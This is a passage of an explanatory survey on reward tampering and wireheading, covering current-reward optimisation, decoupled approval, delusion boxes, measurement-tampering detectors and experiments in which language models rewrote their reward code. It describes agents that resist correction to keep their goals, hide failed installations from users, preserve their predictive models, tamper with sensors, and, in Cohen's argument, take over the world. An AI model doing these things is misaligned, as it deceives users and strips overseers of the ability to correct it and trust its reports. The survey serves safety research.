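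The first assumption, privacy, fails if others can read the agent's reward function. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might then change its own goals to bargain better, make credible promises or resist blackmail, much as a person can make a threat believable by removing their own ability to back down. The second assumption fails if changing the reward function would reveal something useful, for instance through the user's reaction. The third fails if there is a penalty on changed parameters.

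In a small supporting experiment, Everitt and colleagues used the older grid, where the agent can push a word to make rocks count toward its reward. They trained one estimate of future rocks in the goal area and another of future diamonds, and the agent maximised whichever estimate the current reward description selected. A standard agent quickly learned to push the word and collected more reward. The current-reward agent avoided pushing the word and did much better at collecting diamonds. But if it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to rocks, because it could not tell an accident from a correction.

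*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the principle to deep reinforcement learning, where the agent has no written reward function to query and has to learn a model of one. Whenever a new experience brings a reward that this model did not predict, the method trains two copies of the learner, one with the experience and one without. It scores the behaviour of both using the current reward model and current estimates of future reward, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

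One of their seven tasks is a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The agent first trains in a copy of the world without the switch. In all seven tasks, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward, while the ordinary learner exploited the flaw.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried penalties in one grid, keeping the suspect experiences but replacing their rewards with large negative ones. This worked less well than discarding the experiences, because the check relies on letting a copy of the learner go wrong and then looking at the result. Once the memory was full of penalised examples, the copies no longer learned the bad behaviour, so the check had less to detect.

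The method provably rejects any experience that would reduce the intended return by more than 2ε, provided the scoring is never off by more than ε. But nothing guarantees that ε is small. Without clean training beforehand, the method did no better than the ordinary learner in the grid where this was tested. It also wouldn't help with the boat race if the reward model had learned to value the targets, because the agent would then be exploiting the reward model used for the checks. Much of the benefit seems to come from having clean data, since a reward model frozen after the initial training, with no checks, did as well as the intended reward in five of the seven tasks.

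Some researchers doubt that the principle will hold for very capable systems. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy surveys the proposed solutions and concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity, even though many people think such systems would choose not to wirehead. The 2016 theorems don't settle this, because they assume the agent knows which of its actions would modify it.

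### Learning a goal that the agent can't influence

A TI-ignoring agent doesn't resist being corrected, but it can't plan for corrections either. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about a goal that its actions can't change.

In the direct version, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and uses data from the user to work out what that is. In rocks and diamonds, it would visit the user as soon as possible, provided it knew the user was trustworthy. In the counterfactual version, the agent works out what the reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function in the real world. Persuading the user to reward rocks gains the agent nothing, because the persuasion didn't happen in the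 imagined history.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) distinguishes this from a weaker condition, unriggable learning, in which the agent can't change what the process will conclude on average. Suppose users are equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the agent reverses every answer they give. It still learns "rocks" half the time, so the average is unchanged, but what it learns is always wrong. If the process doesn't meet even this weaker condition, an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every possible reward function to steer what it learns.

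The stronger condition is hard to arrange. If the agent is to learn by asking a parent, someone has to define "asking" and "parent" in advance. A direct learner also needs a model of how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants, and it can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended reward. If the model is wrong, the agent might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. And since it still has a reason to seek information, it might interrogate the user by force. As a fallback, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself, so that the user can switch the process off if it causes trouble.

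### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues' method, decoupled approval, still has the agent maximise the feedback it receives but changes how that feedback is collected. The user rates how good an action is overall, including its later consequences, and the agent maximises the approval for its next action only. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for approval of the other.

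Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. If the agent asks for feedback on the action it takes, it receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that it chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and that it tampers half the time. Half of all feedback is then 10 too high, regardless of which action the agent asked about. Feedback on working averages 1 + 5 = 6, and feedback on tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5. The agent therefore learns to work, without the user having to recognise the tampering.

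The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every question. Some such assumption is necessary, since Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that learning is hopeless if the corruption can take any form. But this one is strong, and the method can fail without it. Suppose a bribe raises approval by 10 only on questions about bribery, and honest work brings an approval of 1. If the agent offers the bribe half the time, questions about bribery bring 5 on average, which is more than honest work. If it offers the bribe only 5% of the time, they bring 0.5, which is less. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may often work in such cases as long as the agent seldom tries the bad action, but they haven't proved it.

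The permanent edit from the penalty calculation doesn't fit the assumption either. If the new program returns M for every question, the agent has no reason to prefer tampering, but it also learns nothing more. This is a milder failure than rewarding the agent for tampering.

| Agent in REALab | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
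| Approval, learning a value for each action | 26% | 9.5 |
| The same, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, adjusting action probabilities directly | 18% | 13.4 |
| The same, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from tampering but still did so in 6% of episodes, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. The better of the two decoupled agents tampered at the same rate.

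Most of the improvement came from approval rather than from decoupling. An agent that maximises only its next approval has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. The agents without decoupling mostly gathered apples, but when they passed a block on their route, they picked it up and threw it or carried it off. This fits the penalty calculation, because a short horizon protects against an edit that raises reward only later, but moving a block changes the next reading. *MONA* deliberately makes a similar tradeoff. It adds an overseer's estimate of an action's future benefits to the immediate reward, and accepts that some single-step reward hacking may remain because that is easier to deal with.

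These results depend on unusually good feedback. The approval came from a neural network trained on secure rewards, and the agents took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor couldn't give feedback that many times, and would also find it harder to judge an action that the agent never takes. But the network gave no negative feedback for tampering, so the low rates were not the result of a prohibition.

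### When a penalty makes an agent resist correction

A designer might want both safeguards, a penalty for tampering and an agent that scores future outcomes with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining history-based rewards with current-reward optimisation. But if the penalty depends on the reward parameters, the two safeguards interfere with each other.

In the later version of rocks and diamonds, the TI-ignoring agent accepted correction because visiting the user didn't change its predicted score. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 points for every step at which the parameters differ from their starting values. Gathering two rocks still scores 2 per step if the agent has avoided the user, but 0 if it hasn't. A detour that delays the rocks by two steps loses at most 4 points, while visiting the user would lose nearly 200 in a 100-step episode. The agent therefore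 walks around the user and keeps the wrong reward function.

The penalty adds a direct arrow from the later parameters to the reward in the causal diagram, and Claim 3 holds only when there is no such arrow. Penalising a change in the provenance marker instead would avoid adding one.

The TI-considering agent resists correction even without a penalty. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that this is normal, because most values would lead an agent to prevent further changes to them. An agent that learns while it operates has many chances to interfere. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that a realistic agent might even turn itself into one that no longer learns, to protect its original goals.

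In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues also consider a utility function that punishes every self-modification. They call this easy but unnecessary, since a realistic agent already avoids harmful changes to itself. They also see advantages in leaving the punishment out, because some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster without altering what it does, and it may be hard to write a rule that allows only those. Omohundro had earlier thought it would be easy to build in a "revulsion" to any specific kind of self-change.

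An agent that scores the future with its current reward function would obey a penalty on changed parameters, but it gains nothing from tampering anyway. The penalty is needed for an agent that maximises delivered reward, which can gain from tampering but may also be able to delete the penalty.

Leaving out the penalty also has a drawback. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to stop anyone from changing its reward function, so it would accept a new one from a burglar as readily as from its user. Ordinary computer security would then have to keep the burglar out.

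## What happens when the reward function sees only sensors

Suppose computer security prevents anyone, including the agent, from altering the reward program. A penalty for tampering can then affect even an agent that maximises delivered reward, because the program that subtracts the points is still running. But the program has to detect the tampering using information from cameras, log files or people, and the agent may be able to influence all of them.

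### Pictures taped to the lens

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with another version of rocks and diamonds, in which the agent can see only the four squares above and to the right of it. The reward program uses the same view and gives points for diamonds that appear in the goal area. One special square lets the agent add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. Another square adds fake rocks in the same way. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake object, all of them disappear.

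The agent gets the most reward by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. With both goal squares in view, it receives 2 points per step even if the grid's only real diamond hasn't moved, while an honest agent would receive 1.

Instead of the state Sₜ, the program now receives an observation Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Lₜ), where Lₜ is the condition of the lens. The causal diagram contains the path A₁ → L₂ → O₂ → R₂, in which the agent's action changes the lens, the lens changes the observation, and the observation changes the reward. Claim 6 of the paper is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function.

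Current-reward optimisation doesn't remove this incentive if the reward function scores observations. An agent with a perfect copy of the program would predict the view through the taped lens, run the copy on that view, and get 2 points per step.

The designer also can't just add a penalty for fake diamonds. If two situations produce the same image, a program whose only input is the image must give them the same reward, so any penalty for a convincing fake would also apply to a real diamond. A history-based reward could penalise the step onto the special square, but only because the designer of this grid knows what that square does.

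### What the camera is supposed to show

A picture of a diamond held in front of a camera breaks the camera's link to diamonds but not its link to the full state of the world, because the camera still records whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues define the link to a feature, somewhat loosely, by how the image would change if the feature changed. If the diamond were swapped for a rock, a camera with a clear view would show the rock, but a camera behind the picture would still show a diamond. The designer has to choose which features matter, and the same trick can count as tampering or gaming depending on that choice.

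Suppose the agent puts a good glass copy of a diamond in the goal area, without touching the camera or blocking its view. This is input tampering if the designer's chosen feature is whether a diamond is there, because the agent has broken the camera's link to that feature. But if the chosen feature is whether a shiny stone is there, it is ordinary gaming, because the camera is working properly and the fault lies in a rule that gives points for glass.

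Tampering and gaming overlap most in cases like this, because the agent has fooled the reward function without changing it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a camera's link to the world is also harder to test than a reward program. Anyone can run a reward program on any string of bits, but a camera's input is a whole situation, so testing how it would respond to a trick requires staging or simulating the trick.

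The same thing can happen when the evaluator is a person. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can send error messages where the user won't see them. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If the user tends to assume it left the system alone, training on the user's preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors.

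In Lang and colleagues' model, such training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but falls short of the best possible one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its results look better than they are. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance to make a good impression. The user's standards haven't changed in either case, since the user would still object to a failed installation if they saw one. The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

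### The delusion box

Researchers studied input tampering well before anyone trained language models on human preferences. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. The box is a program that turns the environment's output into the agent's observation. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it. Ring and Orseau asked what four idealised agents would do with the box.

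| Agent | What it gets utility from | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Produces the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids constant use, since the box would hide what it wants to learn |

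The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least p per step, while not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which assumes the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

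Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs. They also note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the origin of current-reward optimisation, would not stop an agent from using the box.

A reinforcement-learning agent in a delusion box is not necessarily harmless, because it has to replace only its reward and can keep observing everything else. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, this agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because it can keep receiving the maximum reward only while it survives.

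### Why inspecting the function is not enough

Alex Turner has argued that the problem would remain even if the designer had an ideal way to judge images. A reward function could take one image from the agent's camera and return the rating a wise and moral person would give it after thinking for as long as they liked. That person still couldn't say whether a completely black image was good, because almost anything might be happening in the dark, and they couldn't tell whether an image of people dying was real or a perfect fake.

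Turner also considers a function that gives an agent more reward for seeing more blue pixels. If the agent can get blue pixels only by looking at blue objects, it will look at blue objects. If it can also show itself a solid blue image, it will get more reward by doing that forever. The function is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from the function alone which behaviour it would encourage. Turner concludes that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, and that the designer has to understand how the world works and what the agent can do in it.

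The argument applies to capable, farsighted agents that see only part of the world, and to reward functions that judge the current image or a modest number of recent ones. It doesn't apply to a function that receives the complete state. Turner has since rejected the premise that a reward function specifies an agent's goal, but many different situations can produce the same image whether or not that premise is true.

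The same difficulty affects augmented states. The state can include a marker for a covered lens, and in theory the reward function can penalize that marker, but a real program receives the marker only if some sensor reports it.

### Sensors that watch other sensors

Adding a sensor to detect the tampering leads to a regress, because the agent may be able to influence each new sensor too. For example, a second camera could watch the lens of the first and trigger the penalty if a picture is taped over that lens. But the agent could also hold a picture in front of the second camera, and the designer might then add a third to watch the second.

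Extra sensors can still make deception harder. Suppose the agent can fool any one camera 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. It would fool five cameras at once 59% of the time, and ten cameras 35% of the time. But if a single trick works on all of them, its chance of success stays at 90% no matter how many cameras there are. A delusion box around the whole reward system would be such a trick, as would one dome over all of Armstrong's barometers.

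When the agent and the reward program share a camera, an agent that covers the lens loses information it may need. Everitt and colleagues note that this loss discourages tampering, but not when the two have separate observations. A camera that only the reward program uses may be harder to reach, but the agent loses no information by covering it.

The regress stops if the designer has a sensor that the agent can't influence. Assuming such a sensor exists is the secure feedback assumption again, applied to one sensor instead of the whole reward channel, and the designer can't make it true by rewriting the penalty.

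### Scoring the agent's beliefs

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard replied differently, proposing to score what the agent believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. For example, Hibbard could not see some dogs but was confident that they were in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Someone who cares about their dogs and judges their happiness from a mental model has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong.

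The method has two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the model's internal states:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h) × u(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of those internal states, and P(z | h) is its probability given what the agent has done and observed.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a diamond is in the goal square. If it tapes a fake diamond over that part of its view, it will see a diamond whether or not one is there, so the image gives it no evidence and its estimate stays at 10%. A reward function that scores images gives 1, while one that scores beliefs gives 0.1. If the agent instead pushes a real diamond into the square while the lens is clear, its estimate rises to nearly 100%, and the belief-based reward rises to nearly 1.

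Everitt and colleagues found a complication when the agent's model changes. Suppose the model stores a 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that uses the first number would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. According to Claim 8, a TI-considering agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, which could conflict with developers' plans to train the model further. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

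Even then, the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can game it by getting into those belief states. In Hibbard's approach, the designer describes things such as people or businesses in advance, perhaps with text or images, and the agent looks for matching structures in the model it has learned. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

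The observations also have to reveal the task at some point, because a belief can't contain more information than the history behind it. Belief-based rewards can work in the grid with the taped lens because the lens starts clear and the agent can clear it again, so a model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it keeps track of the real diamonds. If the pictures were permanent and covered everything, the real diamonds would not affect any later observation, and representing them would not improve the model's predictions. A designer can reduce this problem by rewarding the agent only when the history makes clear that it has done the task, provided such histories are possible.

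A function of the state can also reward delusion directly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility function equal to the reward signal after any tampering. This function depends only on the state, but it is highest where the agent has fixed the signal at 1. In a discussion of *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, one commenter argued that a robot would have no reason to break its camera if it judged plans by how much rubbish they would clear up. Another replied that this depends on what the robot's value function contains, since a value function trained to predict rewards might assign tampering a high value.

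Hibbard showed that the method works in two examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the method needs an accurate model, but that an agent without one would have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair for large errors, but a small error about whether a particular trick fools a particular camera could do little harm elsewhere and still lead the agent to tamper.

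### Asking the agent what it knows

In a trained neural network, the part that represents the diamond isn't labeled. The designer might instead train the agent to answer questions and ask it whether the diamond is really there. Researchers call the problem of getting the agent to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct feedback can't guarantee an honest agent. In one of its examples, an engineer trains an AI system to say whether pieces of code are correct. Suppose the engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss some subtle bugs in harder code. Throughout training, a system that reports what it believes about the code gives the same answers as one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two give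 different answers on code with those subtle bugs, where the engineer most needs an honest answer.

According to the theorem, training may produce the second system if nothing in training favors one system over another that does equally well on the training examples. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn their pattern, then every fully capable system predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly.

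The first result shows that the problem is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. It also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address Hibbard's problem of finding the right structures in a learned model.

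### Experiments on detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases for such methods. In the simplest, short Python programs describe a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector each take several actions, and three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one case, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock after other code has replaced the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements then indicate a diamond that is no longer there.

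Each set has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they may be wrong. In the vault set, 5,000 training examples are trusted and 20,000 are untrusted. About 10% of the untrusted examples are fakes, where every measurement is positive but the diamond is missing. The detector gets no labels showing which examples are fakes. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

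One of the methods uses multiple sensors. The researchers first train a language model to predict the measurements. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognise untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that something like tampering has partly failed, and the researchers hope the probe will also recognise tampering that succeeds. In 2023 this method scored 0.95 on the vaults and 0.86 on a set of stories in which an AI system might deceive its auditors about its profits.

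Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran the method in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and obtained 0.985 and 0.961. They warn against comparing these scores directly with the earlier ones because they suspect the difference comes from details such as the random starting point and the order of the data.

Their own method, ACE, doesn't use the untrusted measurements. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted examples but confidently disagree about some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns to recognise good measurements and the other a diamond. Averaged over eight runs, ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the vaults but did worse on the stories. It may be more useful against an agent that never leaves traces of a failed attempt, since the probe learns from those traces. However, the classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant.

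These scores are high, but nobody trained an agent to get past the detectors. Roger and colleagues created the deceptions themselves and kept the examples fixed. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector also worked well on an agent that had already finished training, but it failed when an agent trained against it.

The 2023 results were much weaker on a dataset closer to ordinary programming, where the measurements are test cases and the question is whether a function is correct. No method came close to the performance of a detector trained on the true answers. In one example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first instead, but it passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nothing has interfered with the tests, so this looks more like gaming than tampering, though the benchmark counts both as fakes.

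Another approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, uses examples of normal behaviour to look for outputs that the network produces in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing outputs by how much they depend on the same learned parameters.

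*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than training strong models with labels from weaker ones in general. In a discussion of the post, a commenter raised the more basic objection that there is usually no clear line between desired and undesired behaviour. If tampering is the best strategy and developers penalise everything they have labelled as tampering, the best remaining strategy is probably one that has most of the same effects but falls just outside the labels. The AI system would also have an incentive not to develop a clear distinction that a detector could find.

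Participants in the discussion reached some agreement that the problem matters less where people can supervise effectively, since tampering then gains the system little, and that extreme plans such as taking over the world may be distinct enough to penalise. The problem is hardest when people can't understand what the system is doing. The vault examples can't show how serious it is, because they have a clear test of success, whether the diamond is in the list, and the traffic system's advice has no such test.

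## Whether agents trained on reward learn the prohibition

Even if no agent could fool the detector or edit the program that subtracts the penalty, the designer would still need the agent to learn from the penalty, which isn't automatic. During reinforcement learning, a training program scores what a language model does and adjusts the model's internal settings so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. The model isn't given its reward function and told to maximise the output, though the arguments so far have mostly treated reward as what the agent maximises.

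A penalty affects this process only when it is applied. If the agent never tampers during training, it is never penalized and turns out the same as it would have without the penalty. An agent that tampers on average once in a million episodes and trains for 100,000 has about a 10% chance of ever being penalized. Whether it tampers when it later gets a good opportunity depends on what it learned from all its other rewards, and researchers disagree about what that is.

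### Two explanations for the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would interfere with the supply of their own reward. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

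The agent has to work out from experience what its reward depends on. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both fit every reward the agent has received.

The hypotheses make different predictions if the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to try this, because it could gain a lot from knowing which hypothesis is right. When it does, its reward follows the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen thinks this would ultimately mean taking over the world.

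The box is correct by assumption, so a better definition of the goal wouldn't help. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful designer could have avoided the problem.

Suppose the designer subtracts points whenever something blocks the camera. If nothing has ever blocked it, the agent's rewards give it no evidence that the penalty exists. One of the interviewers suggested supplying that evidence by covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards are wrong. Cohen replied that the agent could explain this too. If the developers press a button to mark a reward as wrong, the camera hypothesis becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is a little more complicated but still fits all the evidence. Cohen thought that enough measures like this might make the hypothesis too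 complicated for the agent to consider, and wanted people to study whether that could work.

The whole argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it values information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
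5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, in any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen thinks the conclusion is likely to hold in practice but gives several exceptions. The third assumption probably fails for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory that involves Earth and a computer simulating chess games. The fourth fails for a very short-sighted agent, because a test would use up too much of the time it cares about.

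A penalty can deter even a fairly farsighted agent from testing whether controlling the camera would raise its reward, but only if the agent has somehow learned to expect the penalty. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 points per step, and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that controlling the camera would raise this to 1 permanently. Without discounting, the expected gain from the test is 0.0005 points for each remaining step. If the agent expects to lose 1 point for a failed test, it should try the test when more than about 2,000 steps remain. If it expects to lose 100 points, it should try only when more than about 200,000 remain.

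A different kind of agent might not need to learn the prohibition. Cohen has worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome any of its plausible models predicts. Such an agent would tend to avoid covering the camera because it had never done so before.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that reward doesn't automatically become the goal of an agent trained on it. In the usual training methods, reward is a number in the rule that updates the network, and it strengthens whatever computations led to it. A system rewarded for eating pizza may come to value pizza, but the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that it will value the reward. Turner would call the system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

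By this standard, Turner says, nearly all the recent cheating by language models is specification gaming. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended way to appear to finish the task. It may not be aiming to raise the number that a training program would compute. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" in its reasoning may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI.

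Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022. One of the original arguments against this was that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was. That argument fails for language models, which are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, pursues reward by interfering with the reward itself instead of finishing the task.

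In the interview, Cohen responded to Turner's view by arguing that an agent that has to succeed at one unfamiliar video game after another must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should do. The agent can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it "reward". Cohen also found it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. Cohen thought that "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" describe the same thing about the chess program, but that talking about belief makes it clearer how strong a bias the program needs.

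A common objection compares training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care much about how many they have. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and selects only on lives that people actually live. A training algorithm can use a model of the world to train on situations that haven't happened yet, as if evolution had prepared people for sperm banks in advance.

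Much of this disagreement is about which systems people will build. Cohen's argument is strongest for an agent that keeps observing its reward and has to discover new goals as it works. It is much weaker for a language model that has fixed weights and never sees a reward. Cohen expects such models to be of limited use for some tasks.

On Turner's view, a prohibition isn't easy to teach either. A penalty weakens whatever computations led to the tampering the detector caught. That might make the agent averse to tampering itself, or only to the methods that get caught. If the detector caught every attempt in training, the two kinds of agent would have behaved identically there.

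### When the two views predict different behaviour

In a discussion of Turner's argument, one participant asked how anyone should plan differently for a "true" reward optimiser than for a model that games its tasks. The two seem to behave alike except in rare situations, such as when the AI can write directly to the memory that holds its reward, and a deployed model usually has no reward to overwrite.

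Others replied that the difference could matter a great deal for planning. If developers were confident that a model would pursue reward itself, they would worry less about it learning an unrelated goal in training and more about securing the reward. Future systems may also keep learning after release, in which case there would be a reward in deployment.

A prohibition matters most in rare situations. An agent that wants the task to look finished and an agent that wants a high score might both delete a failing test. But if the task is easy and the scoring program is exposed, the first agent can do the task, while the second still has a reason to edit the program. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two agents by testing them only on hard tasks.

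### The 2024 experiment

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports that language models trained in increasingly gameable environments sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function. In the earliest environment, the models could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later they could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished. Finally, the researchers gave them access to code labelled as their own reward function, without having trained them on that step.

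The model edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and in seven of these it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful made no edits in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137, so chance can't explain the difference. The usual training to be harmless didn't significantly change the rate, but training the model not to flatter reduced it substantially.

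Anthropic described the setup as artificial. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and given it a place to write out its reasoning, which it believed nobody would read.

People who read the transcripts made a more basic complaint, that the study had counted every edit to the reward function as tampering. In some cases the model had made the change for harmless reasons and explained them to the user, as an overeager programming assistant might. One reader judged that only 25–50% of the cases were malign, or about 11 to 23 of the 45. Even some of the seven apparent cover-ups looked harmless.

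The critics also found the final environment confusing. The user asked how many training steps had taken place, which the model had no way to find out. The researchers had told the model that its rewards came from a separate model trained on human preferences, but the code labelled as the reward function used no such model and couldn't have been part of a working training system. If so, editing it could not have changed any real reward and was at most an attempt to tamper.

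One of the researchers replied that the edits were objectionable even when well intended, because the user had asked only for a number and the model had rewritten the reward function and its tests. The researcher agreed, however, that the criticism about realism was fair and that the paper should have said some cases looked benign.

The number of tampering cases thus depends on how tampering is defined. If it means any edit to the file, cases are easy to count but include honest repairs. A definition based on improper influence over the reward is closer to what people worry about, but it requires someone to read each transcript and decide what counts as improper.

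Turner put the rate at eight in 33,000, which seems to refer to the cover-ups rather than all the edits, and took this low rate as support for the view that models don't care about reward. But a low rate before training is not very reassuring if training then rewards the behaviour. At a rate of 0.14%, a model starting a million episodes of training would at first tamper about once every 700 episodes, and each success would make the next more likely. One participant in the discussion therefore thought halving the measured rate hardly mattered, but doubted that developers would be careless enough to let a model reach its reward mechanism.

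### Models that grade themselves

More recently, Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories. In one version, the model controlled its reward directly, because the grade it gave its own answer was the reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

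A short proof implies that an ideal reward maximiser would inflate its own grade. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1. An agent that always gives itself full marks collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. If it grades itself honestly for one step and then returns to full marks, it collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r whatever the value of γ. Even the most short-sighted agent therefore prefers to inflate its grade, because the gain is immediate. In the earlier penalty calculation the gain came later, so a short horizon could deter tampering.

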